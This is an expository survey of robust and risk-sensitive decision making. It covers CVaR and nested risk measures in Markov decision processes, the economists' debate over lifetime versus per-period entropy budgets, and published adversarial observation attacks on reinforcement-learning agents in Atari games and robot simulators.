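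Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, report that nested measures are often criticised as hard to interpret and justify, and as sometimes too conservative. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, add that the nested value need not describe the worst runs at all. However, a nested measure needs no extra information in the state, and the resulting plans are consistent over time.

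The figure of 10 is also less absurd if the steps aren't independent, as when one flood closes all the roads. If all ten steps fail together on one run in ten, the two measures agree. A tester who has only the nominal model can't tell whether the real steps fail independently or together. But with enough recorded runs of the real system, she can estimate the static CVaR directly from the totals, without assuming independence or searching for an attack. To estimate the nested measure, she also needs to know what might have followed from each state in those runs.

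### A cautious route on a wrong map

Chow and colleagues tested the static measure on a vehicle crossing a grid with 80 obstacles. Each move costs 1, hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the trip, and one move in 20 goes in a random direction. They computed one policy that minimised the average cost and another that minimised the CVaR with $\alpha = 0.11$, a budget of about 9. They made the map wrong by giving each obstacle a 50 percent chance of shifting to a neighbouring square, and ran each policy 400 times.

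The first policy crashed more than 120 times and the cautious one crashed 5 times. On successful trips, the cautious policy's average cost was 18.9, only about 4 percent higher than the first policy's 18.1.

The theorem doesn't fully explain this result. A shifted obstacle can cause a crash on a square where the original map made one impossible, and an adversary that only multiplies probabilities can't do that. The cautious policy probably did well mainly because it kept its distance from obstacles, which helps against many kinds of error. The obstacles moved at random, so the test doesn't show how either policy would perform on the worst map.

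### An adversary that learns when to spend

Chow and colleagues use their adversary for calculation. *ACReL* trains a version of it against the agent, and this learned adversary is the one that pushed an agent towards lava in the opening section. The adversary observes its remaining budget and, after each step, divides it by the factor it applied to the outcome that occurred. The agent observes only its own position.

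On the lava grid, one move in ten goes in a random direction. The reward is −0.035 for each step, 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava, and a run lasts at most 40 steps. The adversary's budget was 1, 25 or 100, corresponding to an $\alpha$ of 1, 0.04 or 0.01. With larger budgets, the agents learned to take wider detours around the lava.

With any budget that let it act, the adversary was most active at the start, when the agent is close to the lava. With a larger budget, it held back in the middle of the route, far from both the lava and the goal, and even made random moves there rarer than their natural rate of one in ten. It became more powerful again near the goal, where the path comes back towards the lava.

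*ACReL* says the adversary uses the quiet stretch to recover some of its budget, but the paper's update rule makes this doubtful. If the adversary cuts the chance of a random move from 10 to 5 percent, the probability of a normal move is multiplied by $0.95/0.90$, and each normal move then uses up about 5 percent of the budget. The budget doubles when a random move occurs, but that is rare. To recover budget from normal moves, the adversary would have to make random moves more likely.

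The experiment had only ten training runs for each budget. In one or two of each ten, the agent never learned to reach the goal and stood against a wall until time ran out. *ACReL* also considered only policies without a memory, which can be worse than the best policy for CVaR. The "optimal" paths it used for comparison came from Chow and colleagues' planning method, which later work has shown can give the wrong answer.

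### Why tracking the remaining budget fails

That method adds the adversary's remaining budget to the state, much like the counter of bad days in the shop. If $y$ is the current risk level, the remaining budget is $1/y$. For rewards, and leaving out discounting, the recursion is

$$V_t(s,y) = \max_a\ \min_{\xi}\ \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s',\,y\,\xi(s'))\big],$$

where the factors $\xi(s')$ lie between 0 and $1/y$ and the new probabilities add up to one. The planner starts with $y = \alpha$.

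Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this recursion correctly evaluates a policy fixed in advance but can fail when the planner uses it to find the best policy. Their counterexample has one decision and uses $\alpha = 0.5$. An agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room, it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it receives 10.

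If the agent plays safe, the worst half of its runs averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half averages −14, because it consists of the 20 percent of all runs that lose 50 and another 30 percent that receive 10. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. Let $w$ be the probability the adversary assigns to the first room. Against an agent that always plays safe, the adversary sets $w = 1$, so the agent always gets 0. Against an agent that always gambles, it sets $w = 0.4$ and uses the rest of its budget to make the gamble certain to lose, which gives −14.

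The recursion, however, lets the agent choose after seeing $w$. If $w = 1$, the adversary has no budget left to distort the gamble, which is then worth its ordinary average of 40, so the agent gambles. If $w = 0.4$, the agent plays safe, and the result is 6. The adversary does best with $w = 0.6$, where the result is 4 whichever action the agent takes. But when CVaR just measures luck, there is no adversary and no $w$ to see, so an agent in the first room has to choose without that information.

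The recursion swaps a maximum and a minimum, which can raise the value but never lower it. The counter in the shop example avoids this problem because Mannor and colleagues assume that the shopkeeper sees each deviation. The figure of 4 would likewise be right if the agent could observe how much of its budget a real adversary had used.

The mistake can affect which policy the planner chooses, as well as the value it calculates. At $w = 0.6$, the planner assigns the two actions the same value. If it chooses the gamble, it predicts an average of 4 for the worst half of runs, but the true average is −14. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. Hau and colleagues list several later papers that built on the recursion or claimed it was optimal, including work on planning the motion of automated vehicles.

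Godbout and Durand (2025), who also worked on *ACReL*, later examined the cause in more detail in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. They found that the recursion can overestimate even a fixed policy if the policy's actions depend on $y$. The worst reweighting of whole runs may require, at some state, a risk level at which the policy would have acted differently. The recursion excludes that reweighting and so misses the worst case.

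Godbout and Durand also give a small example in which an agent that starts with $\alpha$ at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 reaches the same state with the same remaining level of 0.5, but the best action is different each time. So a single policy that looks only at the state and the remaining level can't be best for every starting $\alpha$, whatever algorithm is used to train it. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

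### Keeping score instead

An older approach, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, avoids the problem by adding the accumulated reward to the state. It uses another formula for the CVaR of a total reward $R$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_z\ \Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - R,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $z$ is a target, and the formula subtracts a penalty for the expected shortfall below it. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise an ordinary average. Let $b$ be the part of the target that the agent still has to earn, which falls by $r$ whenever it receives a reward of $r$. The smallest expected shortfall satisfies

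$$U_t(s,b) = \min_a\ \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\;U_{t+1}\big(s',\,b - r(s,a,s')\big),$$

and at the end of the run it equals $b$ or zero, whichever is larger. The planner solves this for each possible target and keeps the best one.

Choosing the target and choosing the policy both maximise the same quantity, so their order doesn't matter. In the two-room example with a target of 0, playing safe never falls short and has a value of 0. Gambling falls 50 short on a fifth of the runs, an average shortfall of 10, so its value is $0 - 2 \times 10 = -20$. No target gives either policy more than 0, so the maximum is 0, which is correct. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect methods of this kind.

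With this approach, the agent also has less to work out than when deviations were counted. It only needs to know its own score, whereas the shopkeeper had to decide whether a busy day was ordinary luck or an attack. If the agent falls too far behind to reach the target, it maximises its average reward for the rest of the run. Such a run is certain to be among the worst, so in the adversarial version it already has the full factor of $1/\alpha$, and the adversary has no budget left to make things worse.

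However, the score can take any value in a range, which makes the calculation larger. Muni and colleagues point out that the penalty also arrives only at the end of the run, so a learning agent gets little guidance along the way. In endless runs, the standard calculation can even give every state a value of zero. They instead adjust the penalty each time the shortfall changes. If an agent is already 5 below its target and loses another 3, it is penalized for those 3 immediately. They round the score to a grid and bound the resulting error. One calculation then covers every risk level, because each level has its own starting target.

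*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to agents that learn from people's judgements, some of which may be corrupted. As in the original setting, the agent subtracts each reward from what remains of the target, and it needs no randomisation to reach the best CVaR.

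## A dispute in economics over lifetime and period budgets

Nested risk measures can be too pessimistic, but they avoid a problem with a single budget for the whole run, which can give a planner a reason to drop her plan halfway through. Economists have argued since the early 2000s about how serious this problem is. They usually have in mind a lifetime saver or a central bank working with a model of the economy that may be wrong.

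*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004 draft of an article published in 2006) starts from one model and surrounds it with others that are hard to tell apart from it with limited data. A "malevolent agent" then picks the most harmful of these, within one budget for the whole lifetime.

### A budget of relative entropy

The budget limits relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives the next state $s'$ a probability of $p(s')$ and the adversary changes it to $q(s')$, the relative entropy of that step is

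$$I = \sum_{s'} q(s') \log \frac{q(s')}{p(s')}.$$

Suppose a step fails with probability 0.1. Raising this to 0.2 uses about 0.04 of the budget, raising it to 0.35 uses 0.23, and making failure certain uses 2.3. With a discount factor $\beta$, the total is

$$R(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[I_0 + \beta I_1 + \beta^2 I_2 + \dots\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average under the adversary's own probabilities. If $C$ is the total cost and the budget is $\eta$, the decision maker's problem is

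$$K(\eta) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{q:\,R(q) \leq \eta}\ \mathbb{E}_q[C].$$

Hansen and colleagues write this for utility in continuous time, but costs and separate steps make it easier to compare with the earlier cases.

CVaR limits the sum of the same logarithms on every run, while relative entropy limits only the average of that sum, which gives the adversary more freedom. In the earlier ten-step example, the CVaR adversary with a budget of $\log 10$ caused 2.85 failures. An adversary with the same budget of relative entropy and no discounting causes 3.5, by raising the chance of failure from 10 to 35 percent at every step. A separate relative-entropy limit of 0.23 on each step would also give 3.5, so lifetime and period budgets can give exactly the same result if all steps are alike.

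### A price instead of a cap

The decision maker can also let the adversary use as much entropy as it likes, at a price of $\theta$ per unit:

$$V(\theta) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{q}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[C] - \theta R(q)\big\}.$$

The two problems are linked by the usual rule for Lagrange multipliers:

$$K(\eta) = \min_{\theta \geq 0}\ \big\{V(\theta) + \theta\eta\big\}.$$

With the right penalty on entropy, the adversary chooses to use exactly $\eta$. In the ten-step example, this penalty is about 0.63 failures per unit of entropy. It is also the rate at which failures rise with a small increase in the budget, so raising $\eta$ by 0.1 adds about 0.06 failures.

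The price makes planning easier because it doesn't run out. Whatever the adversary has used so far, another unit costs the same, so the planner can work backwards without tracking a remaining budget. Leaving out discounting, and writing $c$ for the cost of the step,

$$V_t(s) = \min_a\ \Big\{c(s,a) + \theta \log \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, e^{V_{t+1}(s')/\theta}\Big\}.$$

The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor proportional to $e^{V_{t+1}(s')/\theta}$, so the factor is largest for the states with the highest future cost. Control engineers use the same equation for a decision maker who trusts her model but dislikes variable outcomes. Hansen and colleagues point out that an observer can't tell from her decisions alone whether she dislikes variable outcomes or distrusts her model.

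### Two days and one hit

A lifetime budget can make someone abandon her own plan. In a small example, a person faces two days, at most one of which is hit. She loses 10 if day 1 is hit and nothing otherwise, but she won't learn which until the end. On day 2 she can choose a safe act, which loses her 3 either way, or a risky act, which loses her 6 if the day is hit and 1 if it isn't.

| Plan for day 2 | Total if day 1 is hit | Total if day 2 is hit | Worst total |
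|---|---|---|---|
| Risky act | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Safe act | 13 | 3 | 13 |

She initially plans to choose the risky act. On the morning of day 2, she looks only at the cost still to come. The hit might not have happened yet, so the risky act could cost 6, and she switches to the safe act. Her total cost can now reach 13, although her original plan guaranteed at most 11.

A fresh budget for each day removes the conflict. If both days can be hit, the worst total is 16 with the risky act and 13 with the safe one, so she prefers the safe act from the beginning. But she is protecting herself against a second hit that she believed impossible.

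The example depends on her ignoring day 1's cost while it is still uncertain. If she included it, the table would be the same on day 2 and she would keep to her plan. The conflict also disappears if she sees hits when they happen, like the shopkeeper who counted rushes. She can then plan to take the risky act after a hit and the safe act otherwise, which guarantees 11 and still seems right to her on day 2.

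### Beliefs rebuilt one period at a time

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, use a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn puzzle to describe a conflict that arises even when no unsettled cost is ignored. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 blue or green ones. The decision maker thinks that between 15 and 45 are blue, and she judges every bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. Someone draws a ball and first tells her only whether it is green.

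Before the draw, she prefers a bet on "blue or green", which wins with 60 of the 90 balls, to a bet on "red or green", which might win with only 45. Suppose she then hears that the ball isn't green. The first bet now wins only if the ball is blue, which has a worst-case chance of 15 in 45. The second wins only if the ball is red, which has a worst-case chance of 30 in 75, so she now prefers the second bet. If she had heard that the ball was green, she would have liked the bets equally, because both would have won. So she prefers "blue or green" before the draw, although she will like the other bet at least as well whatever she hears afterwards.

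Epstein and Schneider call the missing property dynamic consistency. It requires that if two plans are the same up to now, and she will consider the first at least as good as the second tomorrow whatever she learns, she also considers the first at least as good today. They prove that, given some standard assumptions, a person who judges plans by the worst of a set of beliefs has this property exactly when the set is rectangular and she updates each belief by Bayes' rule.

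A set of beliefs is rectangular if she can combine its next-step probabilities freely, period by period, even when they come from different beliefs, without producing a belief outside the set. The robust Bellman equation in the shop example requires the same freedom to combine.

Epstein and Schneider credit the word to Chen and Epstein (2002), *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*, whose first version dates from December 1998.

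The urn is not rectangular, because one number of blue balls determines both the chance of green and the chance of blue among the rest. To make it rectangular, the decision maker must allow 45 blue balls in the first calculation and 15 in the second. The worst chance of "blue or green" then falls to

$$\frac{15}{90} + \frac{75}{90} \times \frac{15}{45} = \frac{4}{9},$$

while "red or green" stays at one half. She now prefers "red or green" at both times, so she is consistent, but she gives a bet that wins with 60 of 90 balls less than an even chance. Epstein and Schneider admit that consistency is a problem in this example. They consider it natural in most of macroeconomics and finance, where people tend to form beliefs about the next period anyway.

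### A limit at every instant

Chen and Epstein apply the period-by-period approach to an investor who is unsure about the drift of a random process, meaning its average direction of movement. In one version, the adversary can shift the drift by at most $\kappa$ at every instant:

$$|h_t| \leq \kappa \quad \text{for every } t.$$

They mention a limit on the average of $\int_0^T h_t^2\,dt$ over the whole run as an example of a set that isn't rectangular. This is almost a lifetime entropy budget, because a shift of $h_t$ uses entropy at a rate of $h_t^2/2$. Without discounting, an adversary that always shifts the drift by $\kappa$ therefore uses $\kappa^2T/2$ of entropy in total.

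The form of the limit also affects how an investor treats small risks. With one source of uncertainty, Chen and Epstein's limit at every instant reduces the value of a plan by $\kappa|\sigma|$, in proportion to its volatility $\sigma$. A fixed penalty on entropy reduces it by $\sigma^2/2\theta$, according to Hansen and colleagues. Halving exposure therefore cuts the adversary's effect by half under the limit and by three quarters under the penalty. Chen and Epstein suggest that people may avoid foreign shares partly because they are less sure of the probabilities.

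### Commitment, or a budget carried forward

Hansen and colleagues agree that a lifetime budget leads to inconsistency if the decision maker returns to the full original set at every date. The adversary could then take back entropy it had used on past events, or on events that can no longer happen, and use it again.

One way to prevent this is commitment. Hansen and Sargent (2005), in *Robust estimation and control under commitment*, let the adversary choose only once, at time 0. The other way is to carry the unused entropy forward as part of the state. Hansen and colleagues call this continuation entropy. With two possible next states, it satisfies

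$$r_t = I_t + \beta\,\big[q\,r_{t+1}(1) + (1-q)\,r_{t+1}(2)\big],$$

where $q$ is the adversary's probability for state 1. The adversary decides how much to leave for each state before it knows which will occur, and the decision maker then keeps to the amount left for the state she reaches.

Unlike the shopkeeper, she doesn't have to detect any attack to know this amount, because it comes from the worst case she worked out when she made her plan. In the ten-step example, the budget falls from 2.3 units at the start to 1.6 after three steps, whether or not any of those steps failed. In the two-day example, the worst case for the risky plan is a hit on day 1, so she carries a budget of zero into day 2, values the risky act at 1, and keeps to her plan.

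This doesn't always work. If a hit on day 1 costs only 2, the safe act has the lower worst-case total, 5 rather than 6, and the worst case is again a hit on day 1. That leaves no budget for day 2, so she would then switch to the risky act. Hansen and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary chooses first. Letting her randomize restores this condition here. She takes the risky act with probability 0.4, the adversary hits day 1 with probability 0.6, and her expected total is 4.2. On day 2, both acts then have an expected cost of 3, so she has no reason to change her plan.

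### Roads not taken

Epstein and Schneider accept that Hansen and Sargent's decision maker will carry out the plan she chose as best, and that this may be enough to describe someone solving a single problem. But they object that her choices can depend on events that never happened.

They compare two savers who have the same wealth and face the same prices from now on, and who differ only in the consumption price they would have faced if an earlier event had gone the other way. With a lifetime entropy budget, the two savers make different choices because the adversary had to divide its budget between what happened and what might have happened. A change in one affects how much of the budget it uses on the other.

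Fixing the penalty $\theta$ instead of the total $\eta$ avoids this, because the backward calculation with $\theta$ uses only the present state and what can follow. But the same $\theta$ corresponds to different totals in different problems, so a planner who wants to guarantee protection up to a fixed total can't avoid the objection this way.

Hansen and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a lifetime entropy budget does not give a rectangular set, and the smallest rectangular set that contains it is "immense". To see why, take some made-up numbers. Suppose day 1 has 100 equally likely outcomes, and after each of them, the chance of a disaster on day 2 is one in a million. The lifetime budget is 0.02, less than half of what it takes to raise a 10 percent chance of failure to 20 percent.

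Even so, the adversary can make a disaster certain after any single outcome if it also makes that outcome much rarer. Lowering the outcome's probability from 1 percent to 0.05 percent keeps the total entropy at about 0.015, which is within the budget. The adversary could do the same with any of the other 99 outcomes. A rectangular set must allow all these next-step probabilities together, so the adversary can make a disaster certain whatever happens on day 1. Under the original rule, making a disaster certain after every outcome would take 13.8 units, almost 700 times the budget.

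Epstein and Schneider distinguish between the models a person thinks possible and the larger set that represents her preferences. The larger set also reflects her reasoning from the last period back to the first, so it can contain models she doesn't think possible. They know of no sensible choice that the enlarged entropy set would rule out, but concede they can't prove there is none. They also suggest limiting the entropy of each step directly, which gives a rectangular set from the start.

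Hansen and colleagues show that such limits can reproduce the lifetime plan. The planner first solves the lifetime problem, then sets the limit at each moment to the amount of entropy the adversary uses then in that solution. In the two-day example, these limits would allow a hit on day 1 and none on day 2. The planner still has to commit to them, and Hansen and colleagues complain that Epstein and Schneider never ask why anyone would commit to one rectangular set rather than another.

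### One kind of limit for each kind of doubt

Two of the original authors, Hansen and Sargent, later used both approaches in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2022). The paper separates doubt about which of several models is best from the suspicion that all of them are wrong.

For the first kind of doubt, they use a rectangular set of "structured" models with few parameters. In one illustration, the parameters describe how strongly consumption growth responds to a slowly changing state of the economy, and how quickly that state returns to normal. The parameters can change from moment to moment but must stay within an oval region around their baseline. A limit at every instant is reasonable here because the decision maker believes that the parameters might change.

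For errors that no structured model describes, they penalise the adversary for its entropy relative to the nearest structured model. They use a penalty rather than a cap because a cap would bring back the enlargement problem, which they summarise as "anything goes under rectangularity".

They also want the decision maker to be able to apply a test that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, which is to check whether the worst-case beliefs behind her plan are plausible. An enlarged set can fail this test because its worst case may be a belief she never considered possible, like the certain disaster above. The combined model is dynamically consistent and lets her apply the test to the structured models, but it no longer has a fixed lifetime budget.

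## Attacking a game-playing agent at every frame or only at chosen moments

In the economists' models, the adversary distorts the probabilities of what happens next. An adversary can instead change only what the agent sees. Researchers often test agents this way when they have been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's policy is usually a neural network that takes in an image or sensor readings and returns an action. The tester lets the trained agent play, makes small changes to its observations, and compares its score with the score it gets without interference.

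### A false picture at every frame

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested agents on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Agents trained with three different methods were all vulnerable. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Brightness levels in ordinary 8-bit images are about 0.004 apart, so the change disappears when the picture is saved in that format, and a screen couldn't display it. An attacker would have to alter the numbers on their way into the network.

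This attack has a per-step budget because it treats each frame separately. Huang and colleagues also compared two limits on the change within a frame. The agent's input is the last four images, each 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all. One adversary could change each number by up to 0.001. Another could divide the same total change, about 28, as it liked, and that total is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. The second did more damage because it could concentrate its changes, which also helps an adversary when budgets are matched over time. In one Pong example, it drew a fake ball below the real one.

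Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, report scores for a similar attack that changes every frame by at most one 8-bit brightness level per pixel. The attack lowered a standard agent's score from 21 to −21 in Pong (the best and worst possible scores), from 34 to 0 in Freeway, and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist.

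The test can't distinguish between two agents that both get the lowest possible score. Suppose one Pong agent moves into position early, so the adversary has to alter five frames in a row to make it miss a ball. Another waits until the last moment to move, so altering one frame is enough. If the adversary can alter every frame, both agents lose every point. If it can alter only ten frames in the whole game, the first agent loses two points and the second loses ten.

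### Waiting until a mistake matters

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for an attack that does its damage in fewer frames, partly because constant interference is easier to detect. They let $b_t$ be 1 if the adversary alters the observation at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and limited the total:

$$b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_T \leq \Gamma.$$

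Attacking only at chosen moments combines a global budget on the number of attacked steps with a limit on the size of each change. The best attack is hard to compute because a run of $T$ steps has $2^T$ possible attack schedules, and each altered frame can change everything the agent sees later.

Lin and colleagues therefore used a simpler rule. At each step, they measured the gap between the probabilities the agent gave to its most likely and least likely actions. If the gap was above a threshold, they attacked, trying to make the agent choose the least likely action. This assumes that a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action when a wrong move would greatly reduce its reward. In their Pong example, the agent has almost no preference until the ball is close, and an altered frame then makes the paddle go down instead of up.

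They tested the rule on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command, changing each pixel by less than 0.007, or just under two 8-bit brightness levels. On average, attacking 25 percent of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. If a whole-run budget is measured by adding up the sizes of the changes, the timed attack uses a quarter as much of it as attacking every step. By Kumar and colleagues' measure, which takes the square root of the summed squares, it uses half as much.

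However, the rule doesn't enforce the limit $\Gamma$. It triggers an attack whenever the agent's preference is strong enough, regardless of how many attacks have already been made, so the 25 percent is an average that Lin and colleagues measured afterwards. Two agents tested with the same threshold could face very different numbers of attacks. An agent that always has strong preferences would face an attack at every step.

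The results of the two 2017 studies also differ on which Pong agents are more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found agents trained with DQN more vulnerable than agents trained with other methods, and named Pong as one of the clearest cases. Lin and colleagues found DQN agents more vulnerable than those trained with A3C in most games, but not in Pong. The timing of the attacks might explain the difference, but the studies also used different agents and different ways of computing the changes, so comparing them doesn't show whether timing is the reason.

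### One or two steps

An agent can strongly prefer one action even when a mistake would do no lasting harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The timed attack often struck on straight stretches, where the agent gets the most reward and so has strong preferences. But a car can usually recover from one steering error on a straight road, whereas it may crash in a corner.

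In the critical-point attack, the adversary first trains a model to predict what will happen after each action. It then compares where the agent would be a few steps later with and without a forced mistake, and attacks only if the difference is large enough. In the driving task, the measure was the car's distance from the centre of the road three steps later. In Pong and Breakout, it combined the distance between ball and paddle with the chance that the ball was about to get past.

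In a second method, the antagonist attack, a separate agent learns when to interfere and which wrong action to cause. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, so nobody has to define danger for each game.

Sun and colleagues also reran the timed attack and reported how many steps each method needed for a similar effect:

| Task | Timed attack | Critical-point attack | Antagonist attack |
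|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 (9.0% of steps) | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 (4.5% of steps) | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | 80 (20% of steps) | 1 | not reported |

Attacking a single step in TORCS usually made the car collide or lose control. On four simulated control tasks, the antagonist needed to attack one to five steps to reduce the reward significantly.

The improvement in Pong and Breakout is smaller than Lin and colleagues' 25 percent would suggest, because the timed attack needed far fewer steps in this rerun. The counts also seem to cover only a short stretch of play. Six steps are 9 percent of about 67 steps, far fewer than a normal game of Pong to 21 points takes, and Sun and colleagues describe the antagonist's three steps as falling within "one life cycle". If the adversary needs two steps for each lost ball, it needs 42 to make the agent lose a game 21–0. A budget of two steps per ball is more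 like a per-step budget, with each ball counted as one long step, than a budget for the whole game.

Sun and colleagues don't state a limit on the size of each change either. The method they use looks for a small change, but the adversary may make whatever change is needed to force the chosen action. A count of two therefore isn't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' results, where no pixel could change by more than 0.007.

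The antagonist is also limited because its policy depends only on the state of the game, not on how many attacks it has left. A counter stops it when it has used them all, but it can't become more selective when only one remains. The adversary in *ACReL*, by contrast, could observe its remaining budget.

### The adversary's own decision problem

Zhang and colleagues formally defined the every-step attack. In each true state $s$, the adversary picks a false observation $\hat{s}$ from a fixed set $B(s)$ of nearby states. In their experiments, this set contains every observation in which no entry differs from the true one by more than $\epsilon$. The agent sees $\hat{s}$ and chooses an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|\hat{s})$, but the next state still depends on $a$ and the true state $s$.

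Suppose the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation. If the adversary shows $\hat{s}$ in state $s$, the probability of the next state $s'$ is

$$\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a).$$

This depends only on the current state and the adversary's choice, which is exactly what a Markov decision process requires. The adversary's "actions" are the false observations, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. From its point of view, the agent is just part of the environment. The agent's worst-case value therefore satisfies

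$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The adversary needs no memory, because $B(s)$ is the same on every visit.

The same reasoning works if the adversary can alter only $k$ observations in the whole run, as long as its state includes the number left. Let $Q_j(s,\hat{s})$ be the value of showing $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ with $j$ alterations left afterwards. Then

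$$V_k(s) = \min\Big\{\,Q_k(s,s),\ \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} Q_{k-1}(s,\hat{s})\Big\}.$$

This is the counter from the shop example, applied to observations instead of customers. In the first entry the attacker saves an attack, and in the second it uses one. Zhang and colleagues' model has no such counter because it doesn't limit the number of attacks.

Finding the best agent is much harder, even with a fresh budget at every step. The shop owner always knew how much stock she had, but here the agent's observation may not reveal its true state, so it can't plan backwards from state to state in the same way. Zhang and colleagues show that a policy that chooses at random can beat every deterministic one, and that sometimes no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state. In a three-state example, the adversary misreports the states so that the normally optimal policy earns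 nothing. An agent that chooses at random still earns something because it ignores the observation.

Memory can help an agent withstand false observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, placed an agent on a small grid with a goal and some traps, and let an adversary report a neighbouring square instead of the agent's true one. Without memory, the agent repeatedly ran into a trap, but a policy that remembered earlier observations and actions earned nearly the full reward against the same adversary.

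### A weak attack is weak evidence

Solving the equation for $V(s)$ gives the exact worst case, but nobody can solve it for an agent with a large neural network and many sensor readings. Testers instead use the strongest attack they can find. An attack that lowers the score to 900 shows that the worst-case value is at most 900, but the true value could be far lower, and only a proof can rule that out.

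In one of the 2020 tests, a simulated walking robot scored 4,620 on average without interference and 4,589 under an attack that searched for the false observation with the lowest estimated value. A stronger attack reduced the same agent's score to 914, even though both attacks could change each reading by at most 0.05.

In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary to solve its own decision problem by reinforcement learning. They compared it with earlier attacks on two versions of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. One was an ordinary agent, and the other had learned to keep its actions steady when its observations changed slightly. The limit on each reading was 0.15 throughout:

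| Attack | Ordinary agent | Steadier agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 3,632 |
| Random noise | 5,486 | 3,619 |
| Based on estimated values | 5,761 | 3,589 |
| Largest possible change in action | 1,836 | 3,624 |
| Based on robust action values | 489 | 3,283 |
| Learned adversary | −660 | 3,028 |

A tester who tried only random noise and the older value-based attack would report that the ordinary agent is safer, but the stronger attacks show that it is less safe. The two-route example has a similar reversal, but here every row has the same budget and only the search for attacks has improved.

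Even −660 may not be the true worst case, because the adversary is a neural network that learns from a limited number of runs. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the adversary.

This makes budgets difficult to compare by experiment. Suppose attacking ten steps lowers the score by 1,000 and attacking every step lowers it by 3,000. The agent may cope better with ten attacks, or the tester may have picked the wrong ten. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten steps from a run of 1,000. In TORCS, a tester who had only the timed attack could have concluded that the agent withstands dozens of false observations, when one at the right moment was enough to cause a crash.

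Lin and colleagues' second method, which tries to lead the agent to a chosen state, shows the same problem. It succeeded more than 70 percent of the time over stretches of up to 40 steps in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the adversary's poorer predictions, so the lower success rate doesn't show that those agents were more robust.

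If both adversaries have the same limit on each change, the one allowed to attack every step can replay the best ten-step attack and leave the other steps alone. If the tester's every-step attack does less damage than that, her search has missed a stronger attack.

### Disturbances that change gradually

Between a fresh choice at every step and a limit on the whole run, there is an adversary that can act all the time but can't change direction suddenly. A gust of wind rarely blows hard from the northwest one moment and from the southeast the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, keep the usual limit $\epsilon$ on each disturbance $p_t$ and add a limit on how far it can move between steps:

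$$\|p_t\| \leq \epsilon, \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \leq \bar\epsilon.$$

In most of the tests, $\bar\epsilon$ was a fifth of $\epsilon$, so the adversary needs at least ten steps to go from one extreme to the other. If $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, the second limit has no effect, leaving only the ordinary per-step budget.

This means the adversary has to include its last disturbance in the state when it plans. It still isn't a global budget, because the adversary can stay at the maximum indefinitely.

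Liang and colleagues tested agents on five simulated robots, training a new adversary against each agent. Among the agents that had learned to withstand the ordinary per-step adversary, one trained with a method called WocaR kept its balance under that attack but tended to fall to one side under a gradually changing one. Their own method, GRAD, trains a growing collection of agents and adversaries against mixtures of each other. Under gradually changing attacks on observations, GRAD's average score was 45 percent higher than the strongest alternative's.

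GRAD also did better when the adversary altered the agent's actions. On the humanoid robot, its advantage was 17 percent against ordinary attacks and 40 percent against gradual ones. Part of this advantage may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the robot, while the agents trained alternately with a single adversary had 2 or 10 million.

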